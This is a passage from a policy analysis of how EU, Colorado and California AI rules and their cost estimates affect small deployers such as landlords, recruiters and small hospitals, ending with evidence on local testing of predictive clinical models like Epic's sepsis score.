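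### Relief that mostly goes to providers

The table shows the relief the Act gives for size, including what the 2026 amendments added for small mid-caps.

| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps | Useful to a deployer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| Quality management in proportion to size | Yes | Yes | No |
| Simplified version of some parts of quality management | Independent SMEs since 2026, previously only firms with fewer than ten staff | No | No |
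| Priority in regulatory sandboxes, where firms test AI under an authority's supervision | Yes | Only in a sandbox run by the EU's AI Office | Hardly |
| Lower cap on fines | Yes | Yes, since 2026, except for prohibited uses | Yes |
| Authorities consider the firm's economic viability when they set penalties | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Yes |
| Official guidance that pays particular attention to the firm's needs | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | Yes |

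Deployers don't write technical documentation or run the Act's quality management system, so simplifying these requirements saves them nothing directly. Regulatory sandboxes are for firms developing a system, and a deployer would usually take part only as a provider's partner. Each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027.

The fine cap does apply to deployers. A large firm that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME, and now for a small mid-cap, the limit is the lower of the two, so the letting agency, with €1 million in revenue, risks at most €30,000. A firm with 740 staff and a turnover of €140 million faces a maximum of €4.2 million, which rises to €15 million once it outgrows the small mid-cap class.

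The European Union comes close to describing this problem when it explains why it included small mid-caps. Companies that outgrow the SME class suddenly face the rules for large enterprises, and the extension is meant to smooth the change. It mostly moves the jump from 250 staff to 750, where it affects fewer firms.

The EU's size classes also count the staff of linked companies. A ten-person subsidiary of a large group is not an SME, whereas a small US refinery can get its biofuel exemption even if a multinational owns it. Firms controlled by public bodies generally don't qualify either. A small public clinic therefore gets no relief for its size, but as a public body it must carry out the rights assessment.

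The guidance may be the most useful part of the amendments for a small deployer. The amendments add Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must publish guidelines, and they let a deployer copy relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment into its rights assessment. These changes lower the fixed cost of finding out what the law requires, which seems to trouble small firms more than the cost of complying. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes a panel of SMEs in which 30% named uncertainty about the Act's scope and rules as a difficulty, while 12% named a lack of resources.

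### A softer duty to train staff

One amendment affects deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, but it did not define "sufficient". In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. Of those that answered the question, 54% said uncertainty about the requirement had cost them extra money, even though they were already training people.

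The Commission proposed to remove firms' AI literacy duty and instead have national governments and the Commission itself encourage training. A text from the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, took the same approach. Under the final law, firms must still take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples.

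This gives some certainty to a small shop whose staff use a chatbot to write product descriptions, but it does almost nothing for the letting agency, because Article 26's separate requirement for a trained and competent overseer is unchanged.

### Later dates for everyone

The timetable sorts systems by type, as Europe's chemical registration did, and gives small deployers no extra time of their own.

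| System | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

The EU's stated reason was that the supporting work was late. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed a 31 August 2025 deadline for technical standards that the Commission had requested to show providers how to comply. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply, and can sometimes assess its own product instead of paying an outside body. Many governments had also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that will enforce the Act.

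This is a better reason for delaying providers than deployers. The letting agency doesn't need a technical standard to choose an overseer, write a notice to applicants or store its logs, but it does need the provider's instructions and software that a person can understand and overrule. If deployers' duties had started in August 2026 and providers' duties later, the agency would have had to oversee a product whose maker had no duty yet to make oversight possible. Starting providers' duties shortly before deployers' would have avoided this, but both will start together.

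The Commission had wanted the duties to begin once standards and guidance were ready, with a final date in case they never were. The law as adopted has only fixed dates. These are easier for a small firm to plan around, and an owner without a legal department is unlikely to follow the work of standards committees. If the standards are late again, the same argument may return.

Consumer groups, some standards bodies and some members of the public had warned the Commission that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The European Parliament adopted the delay only in June 2026, two months before the original August date. Until then, firms had to either prepare for August or count on a postponement. Those that counted on a postponement were right, which gives them a reason to do the same in 2027, as small US listed companies did while the SEC kept postponing the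 audit of their controls.

### Products that were on sale before the date

Many small deployers may have no high-risk duties even after December 2027, because the Act exempts older systems until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers as well as providers.

According to the European Union's explanation of the amended rule, the relevant date is when the first unit of a system's type and model went on the market or into use. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a scoring product in November 2027 can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. A letting agency is treated the same whether it installs that product a month before the deadline or two years after it. An agency that chooses a newer product, which may be fairer, has the full set of duties.

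Providers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone, much as owners of old American factories had a reason to keep old equipment running. Software makers update their products far more often than factories replace boilers, so many could lose the exemption quickly. How quickly depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act equates it with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Products launched before the deadline never had a conformity assessment, so the test is hard to apply to them. The Commission has promised guidelines.

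Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the system's design has not changed. If a town's housing office uses the same scoring product as the letting agency, this deadline applies to the office and the provider but not to the agency. People applying for public housing could therefore have an overseer's protection years before private renters scored by the same product.

### Where the cost figures come from

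Most cost estimates for the Act date from 2021, when it was still a proposal. The European Commission published an impact assessment that year, together with a supporting study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners. In its 2025 staff document, the Commission wrote that there were still no reliable cost calculations because most of the Act did not yet apply.

The deployer figure in the table comes from the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the quality management figures come from CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

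| Estimate for one high-risk system | What it pays for | Who pays | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About €10,000 | Meeting the requirements | Provider | The firm already follows standard business procedures |
| €3,000 to €7,500 | Checks that the system complies | Some providers | The system needs such checks |
| €5,000 to €8,000 a year | Staff time for oversight | Deployer | The use calls for oversight |
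| About €30,000 a year | All requirements for an average AI product | Mostly the provider | The firm does none of this work already |
| €193,000 to €330,000, then €71,400 a year | Setting up and running a quality management system | Provider | The firm has no such system |

An oversight cost of €5,000 to €8,000 a year covers 125 to 200 hours at €40 an hour, the rate the Commission uses elsewhere for staff in information services. If the letting agency scores 8,000 applicants, that is about one to one and a half minutes for each. This calculation does not show how much time overseers need, and the cost estimate predates the final text of the duty.

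The low cap means the fine alone gives a very small firm little reason to comply. An agency that saves €6,500 a year by having no overseer, and risks a fine of at most €30,000, comes out ahead unless the chance of the maximum fine is above about one in five each year. Authorities can also take other action, such as ordering the agency to stop using the system.

### The €400,000 claim and other press figures

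The best-known high figure comes from Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, a press release for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. It says a typical small or mid-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system would pay up to €400,000.

CEPS replied that Mueller had probably added its top estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 for a year's maintenance. Only providers need such a system, so a letting agency that buys its software would pay these costs only through whatever the provider adds to the price.

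Mueller's figure is more defensible for a small provider. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff left quality management out of their estimate because most companies that make AI already have a quality management system. A start-up may well not have one, and CEPS agreed that the costs are relevant for small firms. The official €10,000 is therefore too low for a new company without such a system. The simplified quality management that the 2026 amendments offer to independent SMEs is meant to reduce this cost, but the savings will depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write.

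The €31 billion estimate has a weaker basis. CEPS's study estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of an AI system, which is the €30,000 in the table as a share of investment. CEPS thinks Mueller applied the 17% to all AI spending from 2021 to 2025, though the CEPS study assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk. Correcting for that alone reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion. The Commission's upper estimates are €200 million to €600 million a year including checks, or €1 billion to €3 billion over five years.

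The €31 billion figure still circulates, as in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a 2026 Parliament Magazine article by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE. Its references include the 2021 study and a separate industry estimate based on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, so the article's figure may be a different estimate that happens to match the study's.

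A more recent figure comes from Mills (2026), who in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* credits the Commission with an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for products that already follow safety and quality rules. The AI Act chapter of the Commission's 2025 staff document doesn't contain this range, and its highest per-system figures add up to €17,500. The Mills figure is not a sound basis for a small firm's budget until someone can point to the calculation behind it.

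### What the amendments were supposed to save

The European Commission estimated that its proposed amendments would save €297 million to €433 million a year. The largest item, €223 million, came from removing firms' AI literacy duty, and it was the only large saving that would have gone mainly to deployers. The Commission assumed that each of the 222,750 companies with ten or more staff that used AI would save €1,000. Since the final law keeps a milder duty, the real saving must be smaller.

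Another €68 million to €204 million was the saving from not having to comply before standards exist. The Commission assumed that costs would be 34% higher without standards, using its survey of companies that had pledged to follow the Act early. A fifth of those who answered expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50% to 80%, and 27% expected 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. The average comes to 34% if the silent firms count as zero:

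0.20 × 80% + 0.13 × 65% + 0.27 × 35% ≈ 34%

Among the firms that gave a figure, the average is about 57%. The survey had only 44 responses, and the exact percentages imply that either 15 or 30 firms answered this question. Almost half of the respondents had more than 750 staff, so the survey provides little evidence about small firms.

The saving from extending relief to small mid-caps was much smaller, at €2.5 million a year, which assumes that 1,250 companies save €2,000 each. The Commission says it started from 38,000 small mid-caps, of which 41% use AI, a third of those also develop it, and a tenth of those make high-risk systems. That gives about 520 companies and a saving of about €1 million. The published figure of 1,250 can be reached only by leaving out the 41% who use AI.

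The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, called the savings estimates for the EU's wider package of digital amendments overly simplistic and one-sided. The arithmetic above supports this criticism for the AI part. The centre also warned that several amendments could create loopholes and legal uncertainty, and that looser rules might strengthen the foreign companies that already dominate some markets. The exemption for older products is plausibly one such loophole, though the original Act also had a version of it.

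NGOs and trade unions also objected to lowering the Act's protections. The Commission conceded that a delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because starting on time risked imposing rules that firms could not follow or could follow only at extreme cost.

Raposo (2026) criticises the Act from the opposite side in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that it overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels merely bought time. This is largely true for small deployers. Once the delay ends, the letting agency will have nearly the same duties as it would have had in August 2026, with better templates and a milder literacy rule. Applicants lose something more definite, because for sixteen months nobody at the agency has to be able to correct the score when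 the software marks them down.

### The exemption that few small firms could use

EU law already had a headcount exemption from a record-keeping duty, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Organisations must keep a written record of how they use personal data, including the purpose, the kinds of people concerned, who receives the data and when they will delete it. Organisations with fewer than 250 staff are exempt, but they lose the exemption for any use of data that meets one of these conditions:

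- it is likely to put people's rights at risk
- it is more than occasional
- it includes sensitive data, such as health records, or data about criminal convictions

The condition about occasional use removes most of the benefit. A bakery with three employees pays them every month, so its payroll is a regular use of personal data and belongs in the record. The EU's data protection authorities confirmed this reading in a joint paper in 2018, adding that a small firm needs to record only the uses that meet a condition. But few firms hold personal data that they use only occasionally. The owner also has to study the conditions to find out which uses are exempt, which may take a small business as long as writing the record.

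In May 2025 the Commission proposed raising the limit for the record-keeping exemption to 750 staff. An organisation below the limit would need records only for uses likely to result in a high risk to people. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document on small mid-cap companies* (2025) accompanies the package that includes this proposal.

The higher limit would help firms with 250 to 749 staff. The bakery would benefit far more from dropping the condition about occasional use, because it could stop recording its payroll. The letting agency would probably still have to record its tenant scoring, because the GDPR lists automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about people as an example of high-risk use.

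## Colorado and California: two ways to treat small deployers

Colorado's first AI law also had a conditional headcount exemption. The state repealed that law in 2026, before it applied to anyone, and the replacement has no exemption for small firms. California's rules on automated decisions do not cover most small firms. Covered firms in both states must comply from 1 January 2027.

### Fewer than fifty staff

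The Colorado General Assembly's AI Act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered high-risk systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or something similar. Deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from using such a system. Most also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year and after any substantial modification. Changes from a system's continued learning did not count as a modification if the first assessment had planned for them.

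A small deployer could skip the programme, the assessments and a general public notice. IAPP gives the conditions:

- it had fewer than 50 full-time employees
- it did not train the system with its own data
- it used the system only in ways already disclosed
- it gave consumers the developer's impact assessment

These conditions tracked risk better than headcount alone would. A recruiter that trains a tool on its own past hires may teach it old preferences that the developer never tested for. But the last condition depended on the developer, so a small firm could lose its exemption because the developer was slow to write the assessment. The conditions also didn't limit the number of people affected, so a recruiter with 49 staff could score any number of applicants and remain exempt.

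### Repealed before it began

The Act was due to start on 1 February 2026, according to Plural Policy's *SB 24-205* (2024), but the legislature postponed it to 30 June. Before that date, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop it and the US Department of Justice also filed a complaint, according to KPA, a workplace compliance company. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

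Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The old duties had never applied, so they were as easy to drop as the audit requirement for small listed companies had been. Firms that had prepared on time had the most reason to complain.

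### Lighter duties for every size

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets no minimum number of staff, customers or dollars for its duties to apply. It covers technology that processes personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if that output "materially influences" a decision about someone's job, home, credit, insurance, education, healthcare or public benefits. It exempts some simple tools, such as calculators and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. A landlord who compares tenants' incomes in such a spreadsheet has no duties under the bill.

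The table compares the two laws. Only the last column will ever apply.

| Duty of a deployer | 2024 law, 50 or more staff | 2024 law, exempt small firm | 2026 law, any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Yes | No, but other discrimination law still applies |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No | No |
| Assess each system's impact every year | Yes | No | No |
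| Tell people before using the system on them | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Let them correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Keep records for three years | Yes, of impact assessments | No | Yes, enough to show compliance |

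Losing the exemption therefore changed little for small firms, because the new duties are nearly the ones exempt firms would have had anyway, with record-keeping added and the duty of care removed. Larger firms gained much more, because the programmes and yearly assessments were the expensive part.

Colorado's right to correction covers facts but not scores, predictions or opinions. A tenant can have a mistaken eviction record corrected but can't demand a better score, and has to ask for a human review to get the decision reconsidered. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must look at the relevant evidence and must not default to the software's output. The EU requires similar oversight while a system is in use, but in Colorado it happens after a rejection and only if the person asks.

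Healthcare providers get relief based on their sector, not their size, so a rural clinic and a large hospital chain are treated the same. Providers covered by the federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the Act except when they hire staff. They must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology, and make further disclosures if it helps determine who gets financial assistance.

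The Act also voids contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination. This mostly helps small deployers, who rarely get to negotiate software contracts. A developer can't make a landlord pay for bias the developer built into the product, and a court divides the fault between them. The landlord can't pass on its share either, but both parties can buy insurance. A developer that has met its documentation duties can still enforce such a clause against a deployer that used the product for something it was not meant for.

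### A qualifier and a cure period

Colorado has no size threshold and relies on two softer devices to avoid overburdening small firms. One is the qualifier "commercially reasonable," which lets what a duty demands vary with circumstances. Because the duty doesn't jump at a set headcount, it gives no firm a reason to stop at 49 staff. But a small firm may pay a lawyer more to learn what the phrase requires than the review would cost. The statute doesn't define the phrase and leaves the attorney general to clarify the right to review by rule.

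The qualifier also tends to weaken the duty where it matters most, at firms that get many requests. A recruiter with thousands of requests a year has a good argument that it can't review them all, while a landlord with eight would struggle to make that case. The notice, the explanation and the right to correct data have no such qualifier, so a firm can't cite its volume as a reason to withhold them.

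The cure period works more like a phase-in. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the deployer gets 60 days to fix it before any enforcement action. This provision expires on 1 January 2030. The attorney general can refuse the cure period if they can show that the firm broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

For three years, then, a firm that has never heard of the law risks little. A firm that has heard of it and does nothing is in a worse legal position, but only if the state can prove what it knew. The state will probably find few such firms, because only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and the legislature gave the department $46,190 for its first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee.

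The cure period matters more in Colorado than it would in the EU, because Colorado doesn't lower its maximum fines for small firms. The state's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and each person affected can count as a separate violation.

Starting in 2028, the attorney general must report each January how many cure periods the office offered and how many firms failed to use them. Legislators will have at least two of these reports before the cure provision expires.

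### The fight over the rules

The attorney general had to write detailed rules before the start date. The department published a first draft in August 2026 and a revised draft in October, then adopted the final text on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter that quotes the adopted rules.

The most important dispute for small deployers is over when a score counts as having influenced a decision. The October draft presumed that it did if the decision-maker had looked at the score and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this confuses correlation with causation. A careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool for independent reasons.

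The objection is fair, but the adopted rule, as Staney quotes it, is no narrower. It presumes influence if the firm reviewed a score or ranking of a person before or during the decision, whatever the outcome. The firm can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Past decisions against the score also count as evidence. A three-person firm may well do all this without keeping written records that prove it.

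The rules also require a firm to answer a request for more information within 15 days, confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. AI may not assist in that review.

The Chamber wanted the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules were published, or to be phased in. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar requests from technology and banking groups. The department offered only a statement that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. The Chamber correctly replied that such a statement isn't binding. Small firms are also less likely than large ones to learn informally what the department will tolerate. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules instead.

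Neither side could cite an official estimate of what the rules would cost. The Chamber complained in October that the department had published no quantitative analysis. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days after the proposed rules appeared in the state register in August, a deadline a small landlord would probably miss.

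The adopted rules cover some firms that the first draft's definition did not name. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that financial services now expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, so a small collection agency that scores debtors may have these duties too.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit might delay the start of the new law, and Staney reports that a court order postpones enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules.

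### Who counts as a business in California

California's rules come from its general privacy law, which covers only for-profit businesses that meet at least one of three tests. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives them as:

- yearly revenue above about $28 million, a figure the state adjusts for inflation
- personal information on 100,000 or more consumers or households a year
- more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information

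Zweifel-Keegan describes the second test as "processing" the information, but the statute counts only people whose information the business buys, sells or shares. A firm that receives 120,000 job applications but never sells or shares them doesn't meet the test.

A firm that meets none of California's tests has no duties under the state's decision rules, whatever its software does. Colorado's law covers even nonprofits. California's second and third tests cover some small firms that a headcount threshold would miss because they handle a lot of data, but these tests measure trade in data, not the number of decisions a firm makes about people.

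The rules also cover fewer tools than Colorado's. A system is covered only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. It is not covered if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Similar evidence rebuts Colorado's presumption, but California's rules have no such presumption.

A business whose tool does count must explain the tool to people before using it and, on request, tell them how it reached its decision about them. The business must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer does not have to offer either for a hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job, provided the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. The business must also write a risk assessment, a requirement similar to one that Colorado dropped.

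### Audits by revenue, and what the rules cost

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote these rules, also requires annual cybersecurity audits for businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Businesses above the revenue threshold also need audits if they handle the information of at least 250,000 people, or sensitive information on at least 50,000. Smaller firms have a later deadline for their first report.

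| Yearly revenue | Year that counts | First audit report due |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | 2026 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 2027 | 1 April 2029 |
| Less than $50 million | 2028 | 1 April 2030 |

A firm knows its revenue class before the start of the year its auditors will examine, so it has time to budget. But the deadlines depend on a firm's size rather than the danger it poses, as they did for owners of underground fuel tanks. A fifteen-person company whose business is selling personal data has until 2030 to comply, two years longer than a supermarket chain.

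Unlike Colorado, California estimated the cost. In 2024 the agency calculated that its whole package, which also included risk assessments and other privacy changes, would cost about 52,000 businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. A small business would pay roughly $7,000 to $93,000 at the start and $19,000 a year afterwards, while a typical business would pay $7,000 to $123,000 at the start and $26,000 a year afterwards. Much of the cost seems to be fixed, since a small business would pay about three-quarters as much as a typical one.

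The draft then covered tools that substantially helped a human decide, as well as some advertising and the training of AI systems. After businesses objected, the agency cut all of this in 2025. Its first-year cost estimate fell to about $1.2 billion, and the part for automated decisions fell 83%, from $834 million to $143 million.

Most of the savings on automated decisions came from covering fewer tools, not from making compliance cheaper for the tools still covered. The change therefore helped large and small businesses alike, but it also removed protection for people affected by the tools no longer covered, a loss the cost figures don't include.

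### A landlord and a recruiter

Suppose a landlord has three staff and 40 flats at $1,800 a month, for yearly revenue of about $864,000. Twelve flats become vacant each year, and each attracts 15 applicants. The landlord buys a score for each of the 180 applicants and rejects 168 of them.

Suppose also that a recruitment agency with 20 staff and $4 million in revenue scores 120,000 applicants a year for its clients and rejects 118,000 of them.

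| | Landlord | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 law, had it started | Exempt from the programme and assessments, if it met the conditions | The same |
| Colorado from 2027 | Notice, up to 168 explanations, review on request | Notice, up to 118,000 explanations, review on request if commercially reasonable |
| California from 2027 | No duties | Depends on whether it buys or sells candidates' data |

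In Colorado the landlord can post its notice next to the application form. If the scores come from a credit or tenant-screening report, federal law already requires a letter to each rejected applicant. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) let a firm use that letter if it added the information about the software and the applicant's rights. The draft also ruled out vague reasons such as "internal standards". So the landlord's main work is rewriting one letter and finding out from the supplier what the score is based on. If one rejected applicant in twenty asks for a review and each review takes half an hour, the landlord spends about four hours a year on reviews.

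The applicants may not gain much from those reviews, because the landlord has 45 days to finish one and someone else will probably be living in the flat by then. Correcting a wrong record is still worthwhile, because the next landlord would otherwise see the same error.

If the landlord sent no explanations, 168 violations at $20,000 each would total about $3.4 million, nearly four times its yearly revenue. An attorney general is unlikely to seek that much, but after 2030 the landlord will no longer have a right to cure and will depend on the office's discretion.

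The recruiter can send explanations with little effort by having software fill in a template, but each one has to give the real reasons for that person's rejection. A person has to do each review. At 20 minutes each, reviews would take about 390 hours a year if one rejected applicant in a hundred asks for one, and about 1,970 hours if one in twenty does. The second figure is more than one full-time employee's work in a firm of twenty, and the recruiter might well argue that this is not commercially reasonable.

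The recruiter also has to know which applicants the law covers. The law firm Littler reads it as excluding independent contractors and applicants who live outside Colorado. The text is less clear about residence, because its definition of a consumer also includes anyone a firm evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado. Sending every applicant the same explanation would probably be cheaper than working out who is covered.

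In California, the landlord is far below the revenue threshold and doesn't trade in data, so it has no duties under the decision rules. A rejected applicant there gets the federal letter if one is due, but has no right to a human review under these rules.

The recruiter's position is harder to determine. Its revenue is too low for the first test, but it meets the second if it buys profiles of 100,000 Californians from job sites. If employers pay it for candidates' details, that could count as selling personal information, and nearly all its revenue would come from sales. But a disclosure that the candidate requested is not a sale, so whether the recruiter is selling information may depend on the wording of the consent on its application form. When it works on behalf of a large employer, the employer may have the duties and require the recruiter's help by contract.

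If the recruiter is covered, it can avoid the decision duties by having a person properly consider every applicant. At three minutes each, that would take 6,000 hours a year, or the work of between three and four employees. Using the exception for hiring tools would be much cheaper, but the recruiter would need to know that the tool works and doesn't discriminate. Whether or not the privacy rules apply, the state's employment discrimination rules on automated systems cover tools that make or help make employment decisions. The law firm Seyfarth says those rules were due to take effect in October 2025.

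## Small hospitals and the work of overseeing AI tools

Colorado exempts hospitals from most of its new AI duties, though a hospital's software can do more harm than a landlord's. A patient can die if a medical warning never appears, whereas a wrong tenant score can lead to someone losing a flat. Small US hospitals have few staff to check such tools, and national surveys show how many do so.

### Who checks the tools

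The surveys cover predictive models, which use a patient's record to estimate a risk such as falling, developing an infection or returning soon after discharge. Most hospitals get at least some of these models from the company that supplies their electronic health records. In a local check, the hospital compares the predictions with what happened to its own patients.

Nong and colleagues studied hospitals' local checks of predictive AI models in a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, using a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients. Checks were more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher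 profit margins or belonged to a multi-hospital group.

The table gives federal figures for 2024 from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). Critical access hospitals are remote hospitals with at most about 25 beds. The last three columns show how many of the hospitals that use predictive models check all or most of those models.

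| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Checks accuracy | Checks bias | Monitors after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |

Belonging to a group seems to matter more than size or remoteness for whether a hospital checks its models' accuracy. The share of group members that did so rose from 66% to 76% in a year, while the share of independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%. That drop could be due to chance, since only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 survey used such models. About half of all hospitals didn't respond to the survey, and those without staff to test software may also lack staff to fill in questionnaires, so the true rates could be lower.

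Nong and colleagues suggested several reasons why hospitals skip the checks, including cost, a lack of technical skill and a belief that nobody requires them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

Hospitals have since taken on much more AI that needs checking. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. The share with generative AI built into their health records rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, or 77% counting separate generative AI tools. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive models, but there was no clear gap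 in their use of generative AI. Hospitals that used AI did so for about nine of the sixteen purposes listed in the survey.

### The sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the leading US supplier of health records software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

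In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured how often the model would give a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model would score 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, far below the company's own figure.

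In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, and that its analysis wasn't wrong. A small hospital that reads only the sales documents would have no reason to suspect the difference. Results also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with scores from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

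Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which a hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four large health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

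The new version of the sepsis alarm is clearly better, but it still needs local adjustment. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Even at the right setting, most alarms were false. Of every 1,000 patients at the University of Michigan, about 41 developed sepsis. The alarm caught 25 of them and also went off for about 160 patients without sepsis.

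All four health systems had retrained the model before using it, so the study doesn't show how well it works at a hospital that can't retrain it. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Too few patients to test on

A small hospital may not have enough patients for a meaningful test. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, worked out how many they needed at Stanford, where they tested two models that predict whether a patient will die within a year. They wanted to know whether the models predicted roughly the right number of deaths, to within about a third either way. Their sample sizes fit a simple formula, where *p* is the share of patients with the outcome:

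patients needed ≈ 44 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If 40% of patients have the outcome, the test needs 66 patients. In the four health systems that tested the new sepsis model, about 3.3% of visits involved sepsis, and at that rate the test needs about 1,290 patients. A hospital with 1,000 patients a year would need more than fifteen months to collect that sample. Checking for bias would take longer, because each group of patients needs its own sample.

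Thirteen hospitals with 100 patients a month each could pool their records and have enough in one month. But an average across thirteen hospitals can hide one where the model fails. The sepsis model, for example, gives no reliable score in the first hour of care until a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell into this gap. The share might be even higher at a rural hospital with a slow laboratory, and a pooled result wouldn't show it.

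The Stanford team also avoided following patients for a year or more by asking clinicians whether they would be surprised if a particular patient died in that time. This tests whether the model agrees with the hospital's doctors, who can also be wrong. The comparison still showed that, among Hispanic cancer patients whose records gave their race as "Other", one model flagged only 2 of the 22 whom doctors considered at high risk, and none of the 13 men.

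### The hours for one tool

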